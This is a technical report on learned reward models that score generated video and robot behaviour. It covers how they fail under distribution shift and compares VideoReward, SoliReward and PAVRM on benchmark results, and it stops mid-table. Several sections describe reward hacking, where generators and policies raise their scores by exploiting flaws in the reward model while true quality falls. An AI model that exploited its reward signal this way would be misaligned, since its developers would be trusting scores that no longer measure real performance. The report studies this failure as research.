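# Learned reward models for generated video and robot behaviour, and how they hold up under distribution shift

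## What reward models for video and robots do, and what distribution shift means

In this report, a learned reward model is a neural network that scores generated video clips or recordings of robots at work. It saves a person from having to watch every clip, or an engineer from having to write a scoring rule for every task. Developers use the scores to train video generators (models that produce video, usually from a text prompt or an image) and robot policies (models that choose a robot's actions), to pick the best of several candidates, and to clean datasets. Errors in the scores carry over into whatever the developers train or pick.

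*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way for a reward model to fail. A robot told to wipe a stain off a table sweeps a rag across the surface and stops with the stain still there. The score still rises if it follows motion, elapsed time or likeness to videos of successful wiping. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) measured much the same failure in working reward models. In one video, a robot pours nuts from a red cup towards a plate and spills some beside it. Two of the three reward models tested kept raising the frame-by-frame score through the spill.

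### What goes in and what comes out

In its general form a reward model is a map:

(task description, visual evidence) → score

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 checking methods for robots, uses nearly the same definition. Some developers train a network as the reward model, while others prompt a general vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text and answers in text.

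The task description is usually a sentence such as "open the middle drawer", but it can also be a picture of the goal or a demonstration. The evidence may be one image, the frames so far, or the complete trajectory (the record of one attempt at the task). *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off between these kinds of evidence. A single image is quick to score, but two moments that look alike can differ in what came before them. For example, an opaque cup looks the same before and after the robot fills it. A complete trajectory settles more of these cases, but it arrives too late to steer the robot.

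A reward model's score can measure different things. For generated video, it often measures plausibility, meaning whether objects keep their shape and move as real ones would. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Video Generation Models*, list unrealistic object interactions and unstable motion among the common faults of generators that have only been pretrained. But a realistic clip can show a robot failing at its task, so some judges of generated robot video score realism and task completion separately.

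A success score indicates whether the task is done, as a yes or no, a probability, or a grade from 1 to 5. A progress score estimates how far along the task is, usually between 0 and 1, though some models return the change in progress between two moments instead. A preference is a judgement of which of two attempts is better.

These outputs differ even for ordinary events. Suppose a robot puts a can in a box and then knocks it out again. The success score should end low, and progress should rise and then drop. A preference depends on which other attempt the model compares this one with. Liang and colleagues point out that expected return, the reward a policy will probably still collect, can stay high after a setback if the robot is likely to recover.

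### Learning from comparisons

Comparisons are usually easier to collect than accurate scores, so a great deal of training data consists of pairs in which somebody preferred one item. The Bradley–Terry model turns such pairs into scores. Give clip A the score r_A and clip B the score r_B. The model then sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If clips A and B have equal scores, the probability that the annotator chooses A is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A scores 1 point higher, about 88% at 2 points and about 95% at 3. Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices more probable. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. If A scores 1 point higher, the penalty is about 0.31 when the annotator chose A and about 1.31 when the annotator chose B. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the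 theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on score differences.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score changes none of the probabilities, so a score of 2.3 does not by itself mean that a clip is good. The scores indicate only how items rank against each other, and only for items like those in the training pairs. For two clips unlike those in the training pairs, the formula still returns a probability, possibly one close to 0 or 1, even though no comparison in the data constrained it.

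### Progress labels and elapsed time

The easiest progress labels to produce are based on elapsed time. In a demonstration of T frames in which the robot succeeds, frame t gets the label t/T. With 200 frames, frame 50 gets 0.25 and frame 150 gets 0.75. The network learns by regression, which means training reduces the squared difference between its score and the label.

ReWiND, one of the models that Tian and colleagues tested, works this way. As they write its loss, each frame contributes

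(r_t − t/T)² + (r_t⁻)²

where r_t is the score for frame t of a successful recording and r_t⁻ is the score for frame t of a synthetic failure, which the developers make by altering a successful recording. The added term pulls the scores of synthetic failures towards zero.

Labelling each frame by the fraction of the demonstration that has elapsed is attractive because nobody has to annotate individual frames, but it treats elapsed time as progress. If the robot stands still for 40 of the 200 frames with a cup in its gripper, the label rises by 0.2 even though the cup hasn't moved. The resulting error is modest on successful demonstrations, because later frames are mostly closer to the goal. Wiping a stain is a harder case. In successful demonstrations, the sweeping motion and the removal of the stain always happen together, so the labels can't teach the network which of the two to reward.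 Liang and colleagues make the same criticism about progress that a robot later loses.

ReWiND marks only the first frame's position so that the network cannot simply count frames. However, the network is still trained to predict elapsed time. Value-order correlation, a common test, also favours counting frames because it measures how closely scores rise with time in successful trajectories.

### How often the model looks, and what it returns

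The number of times a reward model examines the evidence is separate from the number of scores it returns. In one-pass scoring, the model processes a fixed set of frames once. In multi-step evaluation, it examines the evidence, then looks again, calls tools or revises its assessment before returning a result. Either kind of model can return one score for the whole attempt or step-level scores, one for each moment or change.

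Among the systems that Liang and colleagues survey, RoboReward and Robometer are one-pass models. RoboReward grades a complete episode with one number, while Robometer returns a progress value for every frame it reads. RoboGaze, a multi-step judge, sends segments of a trajectory to several specialist VLMs and returns a list of failures with their times. A multi-step judge could also return a single number after its checks.

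Robo-Dopamine compares a "before" state with an "after" state and returns a signed change, which its developers chain into a progress curve. The model is called many times, but each call evaluates one pair of states once, so a long series of step-level scores can look more carefully checked than it is.

Giving models more frames also did little to help them tell original clips from shuffled ones. In *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) cut clips into six segments, shuffled the segments, and checked whether eleven models preferred the original. Going from four frames to the largest number each model accepts raised average accuracy by 1.5 percentage points.

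### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in a reward model's training data and those it must later score. Standard reward learning assumes there is none. When that assumption fails, the model may assign arbitrary or misleading values to states its training data did not cover, according to *GIFT* (2026), a paper on robot rewards.

For video, distribution shift typically comes from a new generator. Annotators compare clips from current generators, and later generators make different mistakes. The IsoVRBench paper reports that in GenAI-Bench, an established benchmark of human preferences, 74.1% of the labels can be predicted from the identities of the two generators alone. A reward model could therefore do well on GenAI-Bench by recognising the style of the stronger generator, and it would then have little to go on when an unfamiliar one appears.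 The figure does not show that any particular model does this.

For robots, the scene, the task or the embodiment (the robot's body) can change. A model trained on videos of drawers in one laboratory may have to judge drawers in a home kitchen, or a new task, such as folding a towel. If the embodiment changes, for example from a single arm to a two-armed machine, the same task involves different grippers and motions.

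A change of camera can also affect a reward model's predictions. Liang and colleagues gave several reward models synchronised views of the same execution and changed which camera was in the primary slot. The predicted direction of progress changed more often after this swap than after a rerun on identical input.

The wording of the instruction can also change while the video stays the same. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) give the example of "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". A reward model scored the same trajectory 1 under one wording and 5 under the other, on a five-point scale. The researchers then tested 2,390 real-robot trajectories with 21,673 paraphrases and counted the trajectories that failed under one wording and passed under another.

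The hardest paraphrases turned a description of an action into a description of its goal, or the reverse. They flipped the verdict on 60.7% of trajectories with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 30.0% with GPT-5.1 and 11.4% with RoboReward-8B, a model trained on robot trajectories. This measure is strict because it counts a trajectory if any one of about nine paraphrases flips the verdict. Individual paraphrases flipped Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's verdict 26.4% of the time. Newer general models have come out since, so the comparison between general and robot-specific training probably matters more than the exact rates.

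Some failures never appear in the training data. According to Tian and colleagues, this is because failures take time and damage hardware, and because groups that train robots by imitation filter them out. Liang and colleagues observe that a success detector can reject only the kinds of bad ending that its negative examples cover. If those examples all show untouched drawers, an attempt that opens the wrong drawer will closely resemble a success. Synthetic failures fill only part of this gap. Rewound videos teach the network to give backward motion a low score, but real failures, such as a cup falling to the floor, happen forwards in time.

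### Shift that the policy causes

All of these shifts come from outside. Policy-induced shift comes from the use of the reward model itself. In reinforcement learning, developers look for the policy settings φ that maximise the expected learned reward:

φ* = arg max over φ of E[R(τ; c)], with trajectories τ drawn from the policy π_φ

Here c is the task description and R is the reward model, which stays fixed. The policy generates the trajectories inside the expectation, so every change to φ also changes the trajectories R scores. When a video generator is being trained, the generator is the policy and its clips are the trajectories.

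A learned reward can be written as the true reward plus an error. A policy trained to maximise this sum gains as much from reaching trajectories that the model overrates as from doing the task better. The search therefore tends to drift towards regions where the model overestimates the reward, which may well be regions that the training data never covered. Reward hacking occurs when the score rises this way without any improvement in what it was meant to measure.

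The effect was already known in language modelling. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), light optimisation against a reward model improved summaries, as judged by human labellers, but heavier optimisation made them worse. *SHIFT* (2026), on motion in generated video, treats drift away from the reward model's training data as inevitable where no program can verify the result. In *CoRe*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator against a fixed reward model for 1,000 steps. The reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while a standard measure of motion fell from 68 to 28. The damage can be harder to notice with robots, because task success may rise at the same time, as Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *CriticHack*.

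### What people use the scores for

The mildest use of a reward model is filtering, in which a developer scores demonstrations or generated clips and drops the worst before training another model on the rest. In selection, a frozen policy or generator proposes several candidates and the system keeps the one with the highest score. A robot may do this before it moves, by sampling several action sequences, estimating what each would lead to, and executing the best-scoring one. In monitoring, a model scores the robot's behaviour as it runs. SAFE, a failure detector in the survey by Liang and colleagues, raises an alarm when its failure score crosses a threshold calibrated on successful runs. Reinforcement learning uses the score to update the policy repeatedly.

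One common algorithm for these updates is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The policy produces a group of outputs for the same prompt, and the reward model scores each one. An output's advantage is its score minus the group's average score, and this difference is usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

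These uses have different requirements. Selection only requires ranking the candidates correctly, so adding the same error to every score does no harm, but that error can make an alarm with a fixed threshold useless. Liang and colleagues conclude that uses that put more pressure on the score require higher fidelity.

Suppose a reward model ranks 990 of 1,000 clips perfectly but puts the other ten, which are the worst, at the top. A developer who keeps the top half gets ten bad clips among 500, while one who keeps only the top clip gets a bad clip every time. A generator trained on these scores will learn to make more clips like those ten.

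### What pairwise accuracy leaves open

Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, which is the share of pairs it ranks in the same order as people or reference labels do. They compute it on pairs held out of training. The model with the ten misplaced clips gets about 98%, because it ranks only 9,900 of the 499,500 possible pairs incorrectly.

Held-out pairs also typically come from the same sources as the training pairs, so accuracy on them may be a poor guide to accuracy on new cameras, generators or failures. It is an even poorer guide for outputs that a policy will produce only after training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy may mislead when the current policy's outputs differ substantially from the benchmark's. For language models, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports that accuracy has a weak positive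 correlation with the quality of the resulting policy, and that reward models with similar accuracy can produce quite different policies.

On the shuffled video clips in IsoVRBench, human raters picked the original every time, while the best dedicated reward model picked it 60.8% of the time; guessing would give 50%. Li and colleagues compared nine reward models' ranking on these clips with their rankings on five published benchmarks and found no significant correlation with any of them. With only nine models, they could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, someone who chose a reward model by its rank on those benchmarks would have learned little about whether it detects the order of events.

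Wan and colleagues find that the robotics literature evaluates reward models in two ways besides measuring agreement with human labels. One is to train a policy on the scores and measure its performance, which is closer to what developers want but also depends on the learning algorithm and the rest of the control system. The other is to search for inputs that the reward model scores incorrectly.

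## VideoReward: scoring a finished clip in one pass

VideoReward scores clips generated from text prompts. It processes a finished clip once and returns separate scores for visual quality, motion quality, and text alignment (how well the clip matches its prompt). Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) released it in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* as part of the VideoAlign project, and some later papers call the model VideoAlign. Other groups have since tested it on clips from newer generators and on deliberately damaged clips, so there is a good deal of evidence about what its scores depend on.

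### The preference data

Liu and colleagues collected prompts from the internet about people, animals, food, vehicles and other everyday subjects. They expanded these with GPT-4o, a language model, removed repetitive or unsuitable ones and refined the rest with an automatic rewriter. That left 16,000 prompts, from which twelve text-to-video generators made 108,000 clips. The researchers then formed 182,000 pairs of clips that shared a prompt but came from different generators. For each pair, annotators picked the better clip or declared a tie on each of the three qualities. They also graded every clip from 1 to 5.

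Six of the generators predate Sora, which OpenAI announced in February 2024, and six came after it. The oldest dates from June 2023 and the newest, Kling 1.5, from September 2024. The newer six deliberately account for about 82% of the clips in the pairs, because earlier preference datasets held short, low-resolution clips full of glitches that newer generators mostly avoid. A reward model trained on those older datasets would penalise faults that have become rare and miss the fine detail that now separates good clips. The prompt categories don't include robots, and the section on Reward as an Agent describes how VideoReward fails on robot video.

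Since the same annotators supplied both grades and preferences, the researchers trained one network on each and compared them. The network trained on preferences, with the Bradley–Terry model, had higher validation accuracy at every dataset size. Annotators can often tell which of two clips is better even when they would give both a 4, and the grades lose that information. The advantage was modest on new data, with 72.6% against 70.2% on one benchmark and almost no difference on another.

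### Three scores from one reading

VideoReward's backbone (the pretrained network that its developers adapted) is Qwen2-VL-2B, a small VLM with about two billion parameters. It receives two frames from each second of video, so a five-second clip becomes ten frames. If those ten leave something unclear, VideoReward cannot retrieve more, unlike the models in the section on VR-Thinker and FIRM-Video.

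The input contains three markers, and a linear layer turns the network's output at each one into a score. Each position in the input sequence can draw only on what came before it. The markers for visual quality and motion quality come after the video but before the prompt, so the prompt can't influence those scores. The marker for text alignment comes after the prompt. If all three scores came from the last position instead, the same clip could get a different visual-quality score when the prompt changed. For an overall score, the developers put the three scores on a common scale and average them.

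### What to do with ties

The plain Bradley–Terry model has no probability for a tie, so developers who use it usually discard tied pairs. VideoReward uses an extension with a third outcome:

P(A preferred) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + θ exp(r_B))

P(B preferred) = exp(r_B) / (exp(r_B) + θ exp(r_A))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A preferred) − P(B preferred)

The constant θ is greater than 1, and a larger θ makes ties more likely. Liu and colleagues set it to 5. When two clips have equal scores, the probability of a tie is 67%, and each clip has a 17% chance of being preferred. If A scores 1 point higher, the probabilities are 35% for A, 58% for a tie and 7% for B. At 3 points, they are 80%, 19% and 1%. The training penalty works as in the plain model, so tied pairs move the two scores closer together and clear preferences move them farther apart.

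A network trained without ties often gave the two clips in a tied pair very different scores, while the network trained with ties usually scored them almost equally. Training with ties barely affected accuracy on pairs with a winner. When a tie counted as a third possible answer, it raised accuracy on visual quality from 52.3% to 60.5%.

For motion quality, the finished model reaches 66.0% by this three-way measure, only 6.9 points above the 59.1% that random scores reach. Random scores do this well because annotators saw no difference in motion in roughly 59% of pairs, so calling nearly every pair a tie is right about that often.

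### Older and newer generators

Liu and colleagues tested VideoReward on two sets of human preferences. VideoGen-RewardBench, which they annotated themselves, holds 26,457 pairs from twelve generators, all newer than Sora. Its clips last four to six seconds and resemble the newer part of the training data. GenAI-Bench holds 1,891 pairs from ten generators, seven of them older than Sora, and its clips are low-resolution and last about two seconds. The shift on GenAI-Bench is therefore toward older generators. Neither benchmark tests how well VideoReward scores clips from generators released after it was trained, which a reward model has to do in practice.

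VideoScore, an earlier reward model, can be used to test the shift from older to newer generators. Its developers trained it to reproduce human grades on clips of one to three seconds, mostly from generators older than Sora. GenAI-Bench is close to that training data, while VideoGen-RewardBench uses clips from newer generators. The table gives accuracy, as measured by two groups, on pairs that were not rated as ties.

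| Reward model | GenAI-Bench, Liu and colleagues | GenAI-Bench, Li and colleagues | VideoGen-RewardBench, Liu and colleagues | VideoGen-RewardBench, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | 71.7% | 70.4% | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| VisionReward | 72.4% | 73.8% | 67.6% | 69.0% |
| VideoReward | 72.9% | 69.9% | 73.6% | 73.2% |

In the first group's tests, VideoScore dropped to chance on the newer generators. The second group found a smaller drop, to 61.1%, and the cause of the difference is unclear. Both results suggest that reward models lose accuracy on newer generators, but the first probably overstates the loss. VideoReward is no longer the leader. In the second group's tests, a later model, UnifiedReward-2.0-8B, scored 77.5% on VideoGen-RewardBench and 80.5% on GenAI-Bench.

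Liu and colleagues used only one of VideoReward's three scores, text alignment, on GenAI-Bench because the benchmark's older clips look and move very differently from the model's training data. The 72.9% is evidence that this score carries over to older generators, but the other two remain untested on them.

A third benchmark makes the role of training-data age less clear. VBench-2.0 includes human preferences between clips from Kling, Sora, HunyuanVideo and CogVideo. Li and colleagues measured 66.2% for VideoScore and 50.6% for VideoReward on these preferences, so the model with the older training data did much better.

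VideoReward may partly have learned which generators are good. Each of its training pairs compares videos from two different generators, so recognising a generator's style would have helped it predict the labels. The same shortcut works on VideoGen-RewardBench, where Kling 1.5 wins 80.9% of its comparisons and EasyAnimate v4 wins 16.8%. Li and colleagues correctly predicted 77.4% of that benchmark's labels from the generators' identities, which is more than VideoReward gets right.

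They argue that VideoReward carries such a ranking over to VBench-2.0, overrating the generators from its training data and underrating the rest. Sora wins 47.9% of its comparisons by VideoReward's scores but 61.9% by human judgment, and VideoReward overrates CogVideo by 13 percentage points. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. With four generators, the pattern would arise by chance one time in eight, and Liu and colleagues do not list CogVideo among the training generators.

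### Changing one property at a time

Two clips from different generators differ in sharpness, motion, style and many other ways, so a reward model's correct preference between them is little evidence of which differences it responded to. IsoVRBench, the benchmark that supplied the shuffled clips in the previous section, holds most of these properties fixed. Li and colleagues start from a generated clip, which they call the anchor, and make a second clip that is worse in a known way. The anchor should therefore win, so nobody has to label the pairs.

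They used eight such changes and made 1,000 pairs with each, for 8,000 in total.

| Change to the anchor | VideoReward | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Cut into six segments and reorder them | 60.8% | 100% |
| Hold frames so that motion stutters | 71.6% | 93% |
| Regenerate the motion between fixed frames | 84.7% | 100% |
| Alter one attribute in the prompt and generate again | 74.1% | 98% |
| Generate with 8 refinement steps instead of 50 | 78.5% | 84% |
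| Continue the anchor's first frame with a weaker generator | 73.6% | 98% |
| Use a weaker generator for the whole clip | 77.9% | 98% |
| Use the weakest generator for the whole clip | 64.9% | 100% |
| Average | 73.3% | 96.4% |

Each of the first five changes is meant to alter a single property. When the prompt changes, for instance, the reward model still scores both clips against the original prompt, so the altered attribute counts as an error. The last three change the generator, which alters several properties at once. Li and colleagues included them for comparison with ordinary benchmarks.

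Human raters checked 45 pairs of each kind and agreed with the intended answer on 347 of 360. For regenerated motion, raters also compared single frames taken where the two clips differed most. They judged 41 of 45 frame pairs equal in quality, which supports the claim that only the motion got worse.

VideoReward has the highest average of the nine reward models tested. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B, two general VLMs prompted as judges, averaged 70.1% and 69.3% and had the same trouble with shuffled clips. Newer VLMs may do better.

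### What the scores rest on

A shuffled clip contains the same frames as its anchor, so a score that depended only on what the frames show would be at chance on these pairs. VideoReward's 60.8% is what we would expect from a model that detected the shuffle in about 22% of pairs and guessed on the rest. Some of those detections may have little to do with the order of events, because the picture can jump where two segments meet. The test also favours the reward models because Li and colleagues used the 1,000 anchors with the most motion, in which a wrong order is easiest to notice.

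VideoReward is sensitive to some kinds of motion. It scores the anchor higher in 84.7% of pairs with regenerated motion and in 71.6% of pairs with stutter. Those faults show up between neighbouring moments, whereas detecting a shuffle requires comparing moments further apart. A clip in which a glass shatters before it reaches the floor might therefore score nearly as well as one with the events in the right order, if every frame looks fine.

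Part of the weakness comes from the small number of frames. VideoReward is the exception to the earlier finding that extra frames hardly help. Its accuracy on shuffled clips rose from about 49% with four frames to 66.1% at its best setting, which is still far below human accuracy.

The architecture doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Li and colleagues trained a new model, IsoVRM-Q2, with the same backbone and design as VideoReward, on 160,000 pairs that they constructed in these eight ways. It scored the original above the shuffled clip in 84.9% of the benchmark's pairs. A second model, IsoVRM-VR, started from VideoReward's weights and reached 89.5%. Both models were tested on new prompts but with the kinds of damage they had seen in training, so these figures don't measure how well they handle unfamiliar damage. The results show that a network of this size can learn to use frame order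 when the training pairs depend on it. VideoReward's training pairs probably seldom did, because how the clips looked could usually explain the annotators' choices.

A reward model can also do well on ordinary comparisons between generators while ignoring the order of frames. PickScore, an image model that scores every frame separately, averages 81.3% on the three changes of generator, against 72.1% for VideoReward, but gets 45.0% on shuffled clips. A developer ranking generators by overall quality might reasonably choose PickScore, but its score would not stop a generator from producing events in the wrong order.

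Generators rarely produce clips that resemble shuffled segments, so the 60.8% is not an estimate of how often VideoReward is wrong in normal use. All the anchors also come from one generator, Wan2.2-T2V-A14B. The result matters more for training, where a generator loses no reward by changing a property that the reward model ignores.

### SoliReward and the out-of-domain score

*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) changed both the labels and the loss. Annotators marked one clip at a time as a pass or a fail, separately for physical plausibility, deformed subjects and match with the prompt. Five annotators who tried both methods agreed with one another 77% of the time on these labels and 55% of the time on comparisons. The researchers then paired any clip that passed with any that failed, even if the two had different prompts.

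They also paired passing clips with each other and treated those pairs as ties. For a pass and a fail, the loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry penalty. For two passes with a score difference of Δr, it is

−0.5 log σ(Δr) − 0.5 log σ(−Δr), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 0.81 at a difference of 1 and 1.55 at a difference of 3. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training doesn't limit how far apart two good clips can score, so an irrelevant feature may give a few of them extreme scores.

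Extreme scores matter in GRPO because it compares each clip with the others in its group. Suppose four of eight clips fail and score 1, and the other four pass and score 3. Each passing clip has an advantage of 1. If one passing clip scores 6 instead, its advantage rises to 2.2 and that of the other three falls to 0.4. Among the passing clips, the generator then learns mostly from that one, regardless of why it scored higher.

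Lian and colleagues did not treat failing clips as tied, because two failures can differ greatly in severity. That objection doesn't apply to VideoReward's ties between poor clips, because its annotators compared those clips directly.

The researchers measured accuracy on two test sets. The in-domain set contains in-house clips held out from the training data. The out-of-domain set contains clips from Wan2.1, Wan2.2, Veo 3 and Seedance 1.0.

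| Reward model and property | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
| SoliReward, physics and deformity | 78.5% | 80.1% |
| VideoReward, physics and deformity | 54.4% | 71.6% |
| VideoScore, physics and deformity | 62.3% | 67.1% |
| SoliReward, match with the prompt | 79.0% | 60.3% |
| VideoReward, match with the prompt | 49.5% | 49.1% |

Surprisingly, SoliReward does better on unfamiliar generators than on clips like those it learned from. The most likely explanation is that the out-of-domain pairs on physics and deformity are easier, since VideoReward, which trained on neither set, scores 17 points higher on the out-of-domain one, and VideoScore also gains. Those pairs may contain more obvious failures, or the clips that passed may come disproportionately from the stronger generators among the four, in which case recognising the generator would help. Nobody has tested either possibility.

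The two columns differ in difficulty as well as in source, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much accuracy a model loses under shift. Comparing models within a column is safer, and SoliReward scores higher than VideoReward in both. On the match with the prompt, SoliReward falls by almost 19 points to 60.5%, level with an older model, VideoPhy. When the generators change, SoliReward keeps its advantage over other models on physics and deformity but not on prompt match.

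### Does out-of-domain accuracy predict usefulness?

Lian and colleagues argue that out-of-domain accuracy is a better guide to how useful a reward model will be in training than accuracy on familiar data. This is plausible, since a generator in training soon produces clips unlike the original data. Their experiments show that accuracy on familiar data is a poor guide. Two versions of SoliReward had almost the same accuracy on such data, 78.3% and 78.5%, but the generator trained with the first ended up with a motion score of 0.12 and the one trained with the second with 0.33. They did not check whether out-of-domain accuracy is a better guide.

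In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of five sizes and used each to train two image generators, Seedream-3.0 and FLUX.1-dev. People then scored how well the images matched their prompts. The out-of-domain pairs came from public image benchmarks.

| Size of reward model (parameters) | In-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain accuracy | Seedream result | FLUX result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
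| 1 billion | 64.7% | 69.1% | 74.9 | 70.7 |
| 2 billion | 69.4% | 69.6% | 75.3 | 72.4 |
| 4 billion | 65.4% | 71.92% | 79.5 | 72.2 |
| 8 billion | 74.9% | 71.94% | 81.6 | 73.0 |
| 26 billion | 78.4% | 80.9% | 84.8 | 73.6 |

With Seedream, the ranking by out-of-domain accuracy matches the ranking by results exactly, while the in-domain ranking puts the 4-billion-parameter model too low. With FLUX, the in-domain ranking is the one that matches, because the 4-billion model did slightly worse than the 2-billion one. The case for out-of-domain accuracy therefore depends on one model out of five, whose place differs between the two generators. Both accuracies also rise with model size, which could explain most of the pattern by itself. The claim may well be true for video, but these experiments used only images and are weak evidence for it.

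### Training a generator against the scores

Liu and colleagues trained a generator on VideoReward's preferences with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO makes the preferred clip in each pair more likely and the other less likely, and a coefficient limits how far the generator drifts from its pretrained version. The limit weakened at the noisiest stages of generation in one run and stayed constant in another.

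Under the weakening limit, VideoReward scored the trained generator higher than the pretrained one on visual quality in 88% of comparisons and on motion in 91%, but on text alignment in only 28%. The generator had gained on the first two scores by following the prompt less closely. Its total on VBench, a separate benchmark, fell from 83.2 to 80.9. With the constant limit, all three scores improved and the VBench total rose slightly, to 83.4.

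In the failed run, the problem was visible in VideoReward's text-alignment score, though averaging the three scores could have hidden it. Damage that lowers none of the three scores is more worrying. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that VideoReward may keep scoring the clips highly while people judge them markedly worse.

Wu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how a reward model produces its score. They call a model regression-based if a layer added to the VLM outputs the score directly. VideoReward is therefore regression-based, even though it learned from preferences. In their alternative, which they call generative, the VLM is prompted with the question of whether one image is better than a reference image, and the probability of the answer "yes" is the score. A VLM has already learned to predict words, so this should make better use of its pretraining than a new layer would.

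With both models at 2 billion parameters, the generative reward model kept giving more varied scores as training went on, while the regression-based model's scores bunched together. The researchers take this as a sign that the generative model resists reward hacking. Bunched scores can mean that the generator is producing one kind of output that the reward model scores highly, but varied scores don't rule out hacking, because a generator could exploit a flaw in many different-looking images. It is also hard to compare the spread of two scores on different scales. A more direct test would have people rate the outputs at several points in training and check whether their ratings stop rising before the reward does.

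Human scores of the final images show a smaller difference. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, Seedream scored 80.7 using the regression-based model and 81.0 using a generative model that scored one image at a time. Adding a reference image raised this to 81.6. The corresponding scores for FLUX were 70.8, 71.6 and 73.0. The choice of reference seems to matter more, since using the best of sixteen candidates instead of the worst changed Seedream's score by 3 points.

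This comparison was also on images. On video, Lian and colleagues found little difference in accuracy between the two designs. On out-of-domain physics and deformity, the design that uses the "yes" probability reached 78.5% accuracy, and the one with an ordinary added layer reached 78.7%.

In their own video experiments, Wu and colleagues varied the size of the reward model. Human judges compared clips from the trained generator with clips from the same generator before this training. The share who preferred the trained version, minus the share who preferred the original, rose from 28 percentage points with a 1-billion-parameter reward model to 49 with a 26-billion-parameter one. Larger reward models clearly helped, at least with following the prompt, which the judges assessed. The judges did not assess motion.

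Li and colleagues came closer to testing motion when they trained the same video generator against VideoReward and each of their two new models. People preferred the generator trained against IsoVRM-Q2 to the one trained against VideoReward in 56% of 240 judgements. The raters often disagreed, so the advantage is slight at most.

On VBench-2.0's Motion Order Understanding measure, the generator scored 19.9% before this training, 17.1% after training with VideoReward, 17.7% with IsoVRM-Q2 and 13.8% with IsoVRM-VR, the reward model that was best at spotting shuffled clips. These figures rest on 181 videos, so the smaller differences may be noise. But there is no sign that a reward model's ability to detect shuffled clips helped the generator put motions in the correct order.

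## PAVRM and WMReward: scoring with the internal features of video models

VideoReward uses features from a VLM. A network trained to generate or predict video has to learn something about how things move, so its internal features may be a better basis for judging motion. PAVRM (Process-Aware Video Reward Model) takes features from a video generator and learns from human labels to turn them into a score. WMReward needs no preference labels. It scores a clip by how closely the clip matches the predictions of V-JEPA 2, a Meta model that predicts how a video will continue.

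### Scoring an unfinished clip

Most video generators work on latents instead of pixels. A latent is a compressed version of a video, which an encoder produces and a decoder turns back into pixels. To train a generator, developers mix a clean latent x_0 with random noise ε:

x_t = (1 − t)x_0 + tε

The noise level t runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise), so a latent at t = 0.9 is one-tenth clip and nine-tenths noise. The generator learns to reverse the mixing. To make a new clip, it starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each of perhaps 40 steps. Layout and large movements take shape in the early, noisy steps, and fine detail comes later.

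A reward model that scores pixels is of little use before the last denoising steps. In *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models*, Mi, Yu and colleagues (2025) stopped the generator Wan2.1 at intermediate steps, estimated the finished clip from each latent, decoded it and scored it with VideoReward. The motion scores varied widely between early and late steps. PAVRM avoids this problem by scoring the noisy latent directly.

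PAVRM reuses the first eight of Wan2.1's 40 blocks of layers, which produce a list of features for each small patch of space and time. Longer clips have more patches, but the scoring layers need an input of fixed size. PAVRM therefore learns a query vector q and uses it to weight the patches:

weight of patch i = exp(q·k_i/√D) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j/√D)

Here k_i is a linear transformation of patch i's features, and D is the number of features. If a clip had only two patches, with values of 2 and 0 for q·k/√D, their weights would be 88% and 12%. A patch showing a distorted hand can therefore count for more than one showing a blank wall. A small network turns the weighted sum into a score. The query adds little, since accuracy was 84.2% with it and 83.4% when the researchers averaged the patches instead.

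Mi and colleagues started with about 31,000 videos of people. They used Wan2.1 to generate a new clip from each video's first frame and a caption. Annotators graded the clips for physical plausibility and for deformed bodies or objects. The researchers labelled clips good if they passed both checks and bad if they failed both, and dropped the rest, which left about 24,000. The test set also excludes borderline clips, so PAVRM would probably be less accurate on a generator's full output.

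In training, each clip receives a random amount of noise but keeps its original label. This is questionable at t = 0.9, where little of the clip remains. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes a latent reward model that treats comparisons as less certain as noise increases. In *LatSearch* (2026), the training target for a noisy latent is the finished clip's score, scaled by the similarity between the noisy latent and the finished clip's latent.

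PAVRM is still about 83% accurate at the highest noise levels, possibly in part because large shapes cover many patches and remain detectable under noise. But PAVRM also receives the first frame and the prompt, and the dataset has only one clip for each pair, so it may have learned which prompts Wan2.1 tends to get wrong. Scoring pure noise with the real first frames and prompts would show how much of the accuracy comes from this.

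Accurate early scores let a developer drop weak candidates without spending compute to finish them. *Through the PRISM* (2026) reports such savings from a latent reward model that leaves the generator's weights unchanged. The reward model was far more accurate than pixel-based models under heavy noise.

### Clips from other generators

Mi and colleagues trained a PAVRM on Wan2.1 clips and tested it on clips from HunyuanVideo and Veo 3. For comparison, they trained another PAVRM on clips from those two generators. The table also includes two tests on Wan2.1 clips, one of the main model and one from a separate experiment on loss functions.

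| Noise level | Wan2.1 clips, main model | Wan2.1 clips, loss experiment | Other generators' clips, trained on Wan2.1 | Other generators' clips, trained on those generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
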